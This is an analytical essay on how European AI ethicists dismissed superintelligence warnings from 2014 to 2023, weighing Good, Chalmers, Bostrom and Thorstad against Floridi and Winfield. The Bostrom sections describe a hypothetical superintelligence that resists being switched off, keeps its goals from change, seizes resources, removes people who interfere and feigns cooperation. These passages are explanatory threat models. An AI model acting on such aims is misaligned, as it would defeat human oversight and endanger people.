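# European AI ethicists' dismissals of superintelligence as hype and science fiction, 2014 to 2023

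## What warnings were European ethicists answering?

Between 2014 and 2023, several well-known ethicists at European universities argued that superintelligence did not deserve serious attention. Superintelligence means a machine intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. People who warned about it thought it could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some of the ethicists thought this implausible, some thought it a distraction from harms that artificial intelligence (AI) was already causing, and some thought it a story that suited the companies selling AI.

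The best known of these critics came from philosophy and computing. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, held posts at Oxford and Bologna and later moved to Yale. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, turned to robot ethics. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, taught at Bath and later became a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist in Paris, chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. "European" here means only that they worked in Europe; Bryson took her doctorate in the United States.

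Some of the warnings came from European universities, so the dispute was partly between colleagues. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to make the case for worrying about superintelligence, led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Floridi taught. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose advisory board included the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (University of Cambridge, 2014). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, funded an AI ethics programme at Oxford, and the programme noted on its web page that some people considered the whole subject a distraction.

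### Good's argument of 1965

The core of the warning is much older than the dispute. I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, and his argument takes up a single paragraph. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
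3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers sometimes leave out this condition when they quote the passage, although the worry about extinction starts with it.

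Good himself argued for building an ultraintelligent machine, not for a halt. The abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. In a passage that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would do so within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his timing but not against the four steps, since none of them contains a date. His guess about the design was more accurate. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading systems are very large artificial neural networks.

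The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity* (2010), which splits it into three premises. The first is that there will be AI at about the human level, which most researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. The second is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after. The third is that soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the best human mind as that mind is beyond a mouse's. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war, a decision not to proceed, or active prevention. Chalmers kept the timescale deliberately loose, allowing centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. In 2010 he personally put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said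 he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Two of Chalmers's assumptions matter for what the critics later said. He assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, though he admits that someone might deny this. He also defines intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, by behaviour alone, because he thinks a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious or understood anything. Anyone who replies that machines lack real understanding may well be right, but that reply does not refute this version of the argument.

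Chalmers distinguishes Good's idea from a second one, the "speed explosion". Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling after machines reach the human level takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. As Chalmers says, physical limits would stop the process well short of infinity, but perhaps not before it had gone far past human capacities. This picture of unlimited growth in a finite time gave "singularity" its more dramatic meaning. Vinge introduced the word in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 book. It usually refers to the supposed point when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable.

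### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Academics mostly ignored these warnings. Chalmers writes that Good's paper was little appreciated in its day, and that later discussion took place largely on internet forums, in popular books and at privately organised workshops. Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the singularity hypothesis, names Chalmers, Bostrom and Russell among its academic defenders. Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) gave critics a book-length argument to respond to. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, credits him less with originality than with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic thought.

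Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, summarized the book's argument in a review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). In Brundage's account, Bostrom starts from surveys of experts and reads them as giving a fairly sizeable chance of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century, with a real chance of its coming much sooner or much later. Bostrom then argues that software has advantages over brains because its owners can copy it, edit it, and give it more memory and processing power.

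How fast things would go from there depends, in Bostrom's account, on a ratio:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's account, optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While human engineers supply the effort, it grows slowly. Past a "crossover point", the system does most of the work of improving itself, so every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort. If recalcitrance does not rise as quickly, improvement accelerates. Bostrom did not rule out a slow transition, but he thought a fast or moderate one likely enough to take seriously. In a fast transition, he thought, a single project might get so far ahead of the others that its system could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals were.

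This was the most contested part of the book, even among readers who liked it. Brundage reports that the economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is only a name for skill at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single thing to improve and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that putting more effort into a technology reliably speeds up its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, suspected that growing complexity might stall research, leaving computers about as smart as people but with quicker access to knowledge. Brundage agreed that Bostrom had not settled the matter, but still thought the book had refuted the view that people could keep ignoring the risk.

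The rest of the argument, about what such a system would do, depends on two theses that Bostrom published two years before the book.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. His example is a machine of superhuman ability whose sole aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which can serve a pointless end as well as a noble one. The thesis sounds odd if the word also includes wisdom. Bostrom allows minor exceptions, since a very simple system might have no room for a very complicated goal. He claims only that these combinations are possible, not that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked. He thought a goal like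 counting sand would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals give an agent many of the same intermediate aims. If a machine's only goal is to calculate digits of pi, it calculates no more digits once someone switches it off, so a plan that keeps it running serves the goal better. More computers mean more digits, so a plan that also acquires computers, and the energy and materials to make them, is better still. This reasoning doesn't assume that the machine fears death or is greedy, and it applies equally to counting sand or making paperclips. Bostrom lists five of these shared aims: surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

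Together, the two theses yield the conclusion that made the book famous. A superintelligence need not share any human value, and unless its designers take great care, it would have reason to collect resources that people need and to remove people who might interfere. It might also cooperate only as long as cooperation served its goals, so good behaviour early on would prove little. Trying to state a harmless goal in plain words does not obviously help either. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong: a machine told to keep humans "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

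Orthogonality shows that a superintelligence could have a dangerous goal, but it takes further argument to show that this is likely. Bostrom conceded that the situation becomes more complicated, in ways nobody yet fully understood, if a superintelligence faces powerful rivals.

### The famous names, 2014 and 2015

Few people met these ideas in Bostrom's pages. They met them in the news, in a much shorter form.

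In May 2014, with the film *Transcendence* in cinemas, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek published an article in The Independent. They wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", and that doing so could be the worst mistake in history. They said creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They cited Good for the idea that machines could repeatedly improve their own design. They complained mainly that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on these risks. They named four institutes, including the ones at Oxford and Cambridge. People would not respond so casually, they wrote, if an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades.

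Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that October. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reported the line people remembered: "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." Musk is much more cautious in the longer transcript that CSER published, where he says that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it would probably be AI, and that he is increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. He had joined CSER's advisory board a few months earlier.

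Hawking made his best-known remark in December, in an interview about the software he used to speak. He told the BBC, in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, that creating full AI "could spell the end of the human race". His reason was Good's argument that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

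Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined them on 28 January during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, which Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) covered the same day. Asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, Gates said he expected machines to do many jobs for people first, without being superintelligent, and thought this could go well. A few decades later, though, their intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* printed a fuller text of his answer, in which he added that he did not understand why some people were not concerned.

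Musk also gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, of which $1.5 million went towards a centre led by Bostrom. By then the rebuttals had begun. Brundage complained that many of them missed the point by citing the limits of current AI, since Bostrom and his readers were mostly saying that the problem might be decades off and hard enough to need work now. One can sympathise with the critics, however, because Musk's talk of a demon and a pentagram gave them little argument to respond to.

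Floridi (2016), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, responds together to warnings from Good, Hawking, Gates and Musk. He quotes Good's paragraph with its proviso intact, then the other three, and assigns believers in the intelligence explosion to a "Church of Singularitarians". In his version of Musk's remarks, scientists increasingly think there should be oversight, whereas in CSER's transcript Musk speaks only for himself.

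### The two statements of 2023

In 2023 the warnings came back with far more signatures, and this time the systems in question were already on the market.

The first was an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released that month. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Extinction was only one of their concerns. They asked about machines flooding the public with propaganda and about automating away jobs before asking: "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" Their proposed remedies included independent audits, watermarks for synthetic content, and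 liability for harm caused by AI. The letter cites both Bostrom's book and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors on the dangers of large language models.

A week later the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). According to The Decoder, the researchers who signed included Bengio, Russell and Gary Marcus, who was better known for criticising language models than for fearing them. The number of signatories later passed 31,000.

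On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the second statement, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It included no mechanism, date, probability or policy proposal. The center kept it short because, as the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* explains, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text would let them see how many others shared that concern.

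*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Martin Hellman), along with the researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The signatories also included the chief executives of three leading AI developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not sign. Some critics took the executives' names as a sign that talk of extinction served the companies. That explanation fits less well with Bengio, a university professor who in 2015 had doubted that superintelligence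 would come at all, and who signed both statements in 2023.

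## Was superintelligence only a logical possibility?

Floridi's main reply to the warnings was that superintelligence is possible only in the weakest sense of the word. He argued this in two texts seven years apart. The first, Floridi's *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), is a short piece for an American philosophy newsletter. Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, repeats much of it word for word and adds new comparisons. The argument comes mixed with a good deal of mockery, but a fair reconstruction would be:

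1. Supposing that a superintelligence will exist involves no contradiction, so superintelligence is logically possible.
2. Countless absurd things are also logically possible.
3. So logical possibility alone gives nobody a reason to worry or act. Someone has to point to something in present or foreseeable computer science that makes superintelligence at least remotely plausible.
4. Nobody can do this. Nobody has any idea how to begin building "true AI", partly because people understand so little about their own brains.
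5. Progress in existing technology does not fill the gap, because present machines have no intelligence to build on and because growth in computing power may level off.
6. So superintelligence is "utterly implausible", and nobody should lose sleep over it.

The first three premises are hard to fault. The dispute is about the fourth and fifth, and about whether the conclusion follows even if they are true.

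Floridi's comparison with the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse is a reply to people who warn that if a superintelligence appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble. He agrees, but says we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen appeared. He is right that a true "if … then" sentence is no evidence for its "if" part. But it does not follow that superintelligence is as unlikely as the Four Horsemen. An engineer who warns that a dam would flood the town if it broke is also stating a conditional, and the sensible response is to inspect the dam.

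Floridi grants that a superintelligence would do harm, whereas other critics doubted that it would be able or inclined to. His case therefore depends entirely on superintelligence never arriving.

Russell's teapot, which appears only in the 2022 text, concerns the burden of proof. The philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to find. Nobody could disprove the claim, but that is no reason to believe it. Floridi calls the singularity a case of "teapotism". An earthquake could happen in Japan, and you could be the first immortal human, but only the possibility of an earthquake is a reason to prepare.

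Floridi is right that believers should offer some evidence, but the teapot is a poor guide to how likely superintelligence is. We doubt the teapot because we know how teapots are made and have no reason to think anyone launched one. By 2022, well-funded companies were openly trying to build general AI, and human brains already show that matter can be generally intelligent. Neither fact proves that the companies would succeed, but there is no comparable evidence for the teapot.

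Floridi uses two more comparisons to argue against the idea that AI is gradually approaching superintelligence. He writes that current technology has the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding more zeros still gives zero. This argument works only if "intelligence" means something like understanding. Floridi himself says that machines do more and more tasks better than people do, and he expects some of these tasks to be beyond human ability altogether. Those gains are not zeros, and they count as intelligence under Chalmers's behavioural definition. Floridi anticipates this reply and says that if processing data well counts as thinking, "then we are having a linguistic debate". Perhaps so, but then his claim that current technology has zero intelligence has no bearing on the danger either.

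The tree analogy is a better argument. Floridi, crediting the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, writes that climbing a tree is not the first step towards the moon, because the journey ends at the top of the tree. The climber gets nearer to the moon with every branch, so it is possible to make measurable progress on a route that cannot reach its destination. This is a fair warning against treating every new product, such as a car that parks itself, as a step towards superintelligence. But it is a reason for disbelief only if one knows that current methods have a similar limit, which would require either a theory of where they stop or having seen them stop.

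### Turkeys, transistors and S-curves

Floridi complains that when all else fails, believers bring up Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He answers with a joke from The Economist. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 pounds in 2014, so on present trends turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000. The arithmetic is sound, but it is a mistake to assume that the growth will continue. Turkeys grew about 1% heavier each year, and another 150 years at that rate would produce a bird of roughly 128 pounds.

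Growth that looks exponential, Floridi points out, may be the beginning of an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply, slows, and flattens. The standard example is the logistic curve:

x(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and m is the time at which x reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is approximately K × e^(r(t − m)), which is exponential growth. The S-curve is always below the exponential by a percentage equal to the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling the gap is 1%, which ordinary noise in the data would hide.

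Early data do not show how high the ceiling is either. The three quantities below all start at 1 and at first double every two years.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

With real measurements, nobody could tell the columns apart in the first ten years. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold delays the flattening by about twenty years and barely changes the early figures.

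So Floridi is right that extending Moore's law cannot establish that superintelligence will arrive. But nobody knows where the curve will flatten, so nobody can be sure that it will flatten early. An S-shaped curve could level off below human ability or far above it, and only the second would be enough for Bostrom's argument.

Floridi also uses "superintelligence" and "singularity" interchangeably. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) finds three separate ideas in careful accounts of the singularity: superintelligence, acceleration, and a break in human history. Floridi's turkey example is an argument against acceleration only.

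### Winfield and faster-than-light travel

Winfield argued similarly but reached a milder conclusion. In August 2014 The Observer published his article under the headline "Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster". The text he submitted, which he later put on his blog, is more careful than the headline. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, Winfield (2014) accuses worriers of the fallacy of singling out one hypothesis for attention when no evidence favours it over its many rivals.

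Winfield used faster-than-light travel as an analogy. Suppose someone says we might invent it within 100 years, then describes the nightmares that could follow from its misuse. By the end you will want to forget climate change and stop the research, although nobody has given you any reason to expect the invention. Winfield thought the gap between the AI of 2014 and human-equivalent AI was about as wide as the gap between current space flight and practical faster-than-light flight. It might even be wider, since physicists have candidate designs for faster-than-light travel that are consistent with general relativity, while nobody has a theory of general intelligence.

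The fallacy is real, but Winfield's comparison with faster-than-light travel is doubtful. Nobody has observed anything travelling faster than light, whereas eight billion people have general intelligence. And if there is no theory of general intelligence, Winfield cannot measure how far off it is. His later remarks have the same problem. In euRobotics' *Robots not smarter than humans for centuries says robot expert Alan Winfield*, he says the wait could be hundreds of years because "we don't know how human intelligence works". That is a good reason to distrust any confident estimate, including a long one.

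Winfield's other argument is that the danger requires a chain of "big ifs":

1. People succeed in building human-equivalent AI.
2. That AI acquires a full understanding of how it works.
3. It succeeds in improving itself until it is superintelligent.
4. It starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

He concludes that the risk is "not impossible" but improbable. He gives no numbers, so "improbable" could describe a risk that anyone would ignore or one that ought to frighten governments. If each step has a 50% chance of following from the ones before, the whole chain has a chance of about 3%. At 80% per step the chance is about 33%, and at 10% it is 0.001%.

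The second link also seems unnecessary. Engineers improve neural networks that they do not fully understand by trying changes and keeping the ones that work, and a machine might do the same. Human engineers might also improve a system past the human level themselves. Multiplying probabilities along one chain gives too low a total if other chains lead to the same outcome. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several writers who complain that people misread the case for catastrophic risk as a single story in which every step must happen, when it covers many possible paths.

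Winfield was less dismissive than this suggests. He wanted people to be "cautious and prepared". Bostrom had complained that plenty of people were trying to build a superintelligence but hardly anyone was working on how to control one. Winfield wrote that he agreed completely, and counted himself among the few working on control.

### The energy needed to evolve a mind

Winfield also tried to rule out evolution as a route to human-level AI. The other two broad approaches he saw were designing it and reverse-engineering it from the brain. Evolution is attractive because nobody has to understand intelligence first. Researchers set up a population of simulated creatures, keep the ones that do best, and repeat. Chalmers had suggested that if this produced a human-level AI, people could soon extend the process to produce something better.

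In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* (2014), Winfield began by estimating how much energy natural evolution had used. For each of seven stages of human ancestry, from single-celled organisms to hominids, he estimated an individual's energy use, the population size and the number of generations. The total came to about 8,000 exajoules (1 EJ is 10^18 joules), which he treated as a lower bound. His upper bound was all the energy that living things have ever captured by photosynthesis, about 5.7 × 10^12 EJ. The upper bound is some 700 million times the lower, so the true figure is very uncertain.

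For artificial evolution he used a simple formula:

E = g × p × e

The total energy E is the number of generations g, times the population p, times the energy e needed to simulate and test one creature. A typical experiment of the time might test 100 simulated robots in each of 1,000 generations to get a controller with perhaps 100 artificial neurons. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons. In a blog post on the same work, Winfield (2014), in *Estimating the energy cost of evolution*, puts in the numbers:

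- Simulating and testing one creature with a brain as complex as a human's might take 0.1 EJ.
- Generations, populations, other species evolving alongside, and failed runs multiply this by a million, giving 100,000 EJ.
- People used about 539 EJ in 2010, so the project would need the world's whole energy supply for about 200 years.

Winfield calls the factor of a million very optimistic, and it does look low, since the simple robot experiment already involves 100,000 tests. But he admits that it is "almost certainly not a safe assumption" that the AI would need a brain as complex as ours. The figure for a single test is also an extrapolation from robots with tiny brains.

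Even if the estimate is right, it rules out only one of his three routes, and the systems that later transformed the field were not built that way. Their developers adjust a network's connections directly to reduce its errors, largely on text that people have already written, so they don't have to breed and discard a million simulated brains. Some forecasters draw the opposite argument from evolution's energy use. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*, a post on an online forum, treats it as an upper bound, on the reasoning that a wasteful process did produce intelligence once and engineers may find a more efficient one.

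A machine can also win while wasting energy. Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, reports that when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it used around 50,000 times as much energy as Sedol did. The essay also argues against expecting faster chips to be enough on their own. A cathedral may take 150,000 tons of marble, Winfield writes, but it also takes a design and people who know how to build.

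### What did the experts expect?

Bostrom had evidence that superintelligence was more than a logical possibility, although that evidence was expert opinion. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported asking experts in 2012 and 2013 when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They wrote to participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Of 549 people, 170 (31%) replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers replied, and their median dates for the same probabilities were 2050 and 2070.

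Nobody knows what the other 69% thought. In the invitation, Müller and Bostrom told recipients that the results would go into Bostrom's book on superintelligence, and urged them to answer even if they found the exercise "futile or misguided". People who did find it so were probably the most likely to delete the email. Low response rates are common in this field. A much larger survey in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The answers are also unstable. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports on a 2019 survey of people who had answered a similar one three years earlier. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076.

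Floridi had no faith in such forecasts and lists embarrassing failures. Gates predicted in 2004 that spam would be solved in two years. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, promised to eat his words if the internet did not collapse in 1996, and in 1997 he put his article through a food processor and drank it. Floridi adds that Kurzweil's date for true AI, 2029, falls just after Kurzweil's eightieth birthday. He also warns that people with "abundant financial reasons" to say something is possible are the last people to ask.

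But Metcalfe's mistake was to underrate a technology. If experts are bad at predicting dates, one should take both earlier and later dates seriously. Their record does not justify replacing "perhaps by 2050" with "never", which is also an expert's forecast.

The surveys do show that these views were ordinary in the field and not limited to cranks, even if everyone who held them was wrong. Floridi compared believers in the singularity to people in tinfoil hats, but in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 54% of respondents thought a stated argument for an intelligence explosion had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

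### Small chances of large losses

Even a small chance of catastrophe may be worth acting on if the loss would be large enough. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that superintelligence kills everyone this century. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8 million lives. If a $100 million research programme reduced that chance by a hundredth, from 0.1% to 0.099%, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation. That is $1,250 per life, far less than rich countries typically spend to prevent a death.

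One in a thousand is lower than many researchers' estimates. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, the median respondent gave a 2% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

Sums like this can justify worrying about anything. When Floridi heard people at conferences say that it was better to be safe than sorry, he answered that by the same logic you should always carry a wooden stake in case you meet a vampire. Defenders of the sum cannot simply dismiss this objection, because a large enough loss can offset any tiny probability. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10^16 future lives is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, yet nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from no chance at all. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who gets his victim's wallet by promising an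 astronomical reward.

But people buy fire insurance against risks of roughly one in a thousand. If there is some evidence for a figure near that, the comparison with a vampire is irrelevant. If "one in a thousand" only means "not contradictory", Floridi is right to reject the calculation. The other invented number, the hundredth by which research would reduce the risk, is just as suspect. The calculation therefore cannot replace an argument about how likely superintelligence is.

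### Thorstad's case against the explosion

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the sceptical case much more carefully. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, a prospect Floridi and Winfield thought very remote. But he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect a long period of accelerating self-improvement to follow.

His target is easiest to see in Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance. Call the system's intelligence I, and suppose that optimization power grows in step with it. Then everything depends on recalcitrance:

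- If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of growth is proportional to I, and growth is exponential.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the rate is constant, and intelligence grows in a straight line.

Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls. In the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that most of the evidence suggests recalcitrance rises.

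Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Progress faces physical limits too, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, performance improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

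Bostrom had used Moore's law to support the idea of falling recalcitrance, reasoning that capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Capacity is also not the same as intelligence. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Floridi's complaint about Moore's law therefore did apply to part of Bostrom's argument, though Thorstad was the one who showed which part.

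Thorstad gives an example similar to the turkeys. A model published in 1960 implied that the world's population, now a little over eight billion, would become infinite in 2026 if growth continued on trend.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author reply by distinguishing the strong version of the hypothesis, which Thorstad attacks, from a weak version that they argue is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. They also argue that evidence from machine learning makes strong growth plausible. Much depends on whether copies of an AI researcher are as useful as additional human researchers. In a discussion of the paper, the co-author imagines copying Ava, a talented engineer, and argues that many Avas would do better than the same number of new recruits, because the quality of recruits would fall as the lab worked through the pool of talent. A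 critic answers that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, though neither of them could point to a case where anyone had tried it.

Thorstad says that people who expect catastrophe without an intelligence explosion have more to prove. They must show how less powerful machines could destroy humanity when people have time to notice and respond, and why work on the problem cannot wait. He does not claim that slower growth would make AI safe, and it would not. His demand is fair, but it concerns how bad the danger is and how quickly it might come. It does not support the claim that human-level AI will never arrive.

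### Implausible, or unknown?

Thorstad also became more careful in his wording. In the abstract of his 2022 working paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he wrote that the hypothesis rests on "implausible" growth assumptions, which he changed to "undersupported" in the published version. Floridi's argument needs the same correction, from a claim of implausibility to a claim of insufficient support.

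Floridi infers what will happen ("utterly implausible") from what people know ("We have no idea how to begin"). That inference requires the premise that people do not build what they do not understand. Winfield's work on evolution counts against this premise, since the appeal of evolving an AI was that nobody would have to understand it. Natural evolution produced human brains without any understanding. Floridi's own example of AlphaZero also counts against the premise, because the program learned to play Go better than any human from the rules alone. Developers have since built far more general systems without first working out how the brain produces intelligence.

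Floridi insists that true AI is logically possible, so he does not justify "never" by arguing that machines cannot be intelligent. The philosopher John Searle did argue that computers cannot think, because they only manipulate symbols, but Floridi puts him in the "Church of AItheism" and says that its faith is as misplaced as the other church's. Floridi instead compares true AI to a calculation that would take longer than the life of the universe. We can work out how long a calculation would take from its number of steps and the computer's speed, but nobody has comparable figures for true AI.

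Ignorance does support low confidence in any particular date. This is a good reply to Kurzweil's date of 2029 but a weak one to Bostrom. According to *Energetics of the brain and AI*, a post on the blog of Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, people concerned about superintelligence are generally agnostic about how soon it might come.

In 2022 Floridi scolded experts who "timidly hide behind" a "not yet" instead of saying "never". He argued that if "not yet" were the truth about *Terminator*, "we should panic. Immediately." But his evidence supports only "nobody knows", which justifies Winfield's advice to be cautious and prepared, not panic.

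## What did they say machines would not do, and what happened?

Nobody can check a forecast that superintelligence will never arrive, because it could always arrive later. But the critics also made smaller claims about what machines could not do, or would not do soon, and by December 2026 most of these had a clear outcome.

Most of the claims are Floridi's. He offered a bet in his 2015 newsletter piece, and in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) gave Financial Times readers several examples of what computers could not do. In *GPT-3*, Floridi and Chiriatti (2020) put questions to an early large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Floridi (2023) put questions to ChatGPT in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*. One forecast comes from Tony Prescott, a cognitive neuroscientist in Sheffield, in *Why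 artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind* (2015). Many of the claims concern the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

| Claim | Who and when | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many people in AI think a machine is close to passing the Turing test, within five years | Eric Schmidt, 2013 | Too early by about seven years |
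| No program will win the Loebner Prize gold medal before 16 July 2018 | Floridi, 2015 | Right |
| It will be a long time before such tests show anything except how far machines lag behind | Prescott, 2015 | A program passed about ten years later |
| There has been no progress on the Turing test | Floridi, 2016 | Fair about the contest entries, but a poor guide to the next decade |
| Existing technologies are not a step towards full AI | Floridi, 2016 | Wrong about performance; not testable if "full AI" requires understanding |
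| A program cannot say whether the car or the parking space was too small | Floridi, 2016 | True of the program he quoted; language models now answer such questions |
| A Roomba will never book itself a holiday | Floridi, 2016 | Still true of Roombas; other software books travel |
| GPT-3 fails questions in mathematics, meaning and ethics | Floridi and Chiriatti, 2020 | Right about GPT-3; later models do far harder mathematics |
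| AI has the intelligence of an abacus, now and for the foreseeable future | Floridi, 2022 | Wrong about performance; not testable as a claim about understanding |
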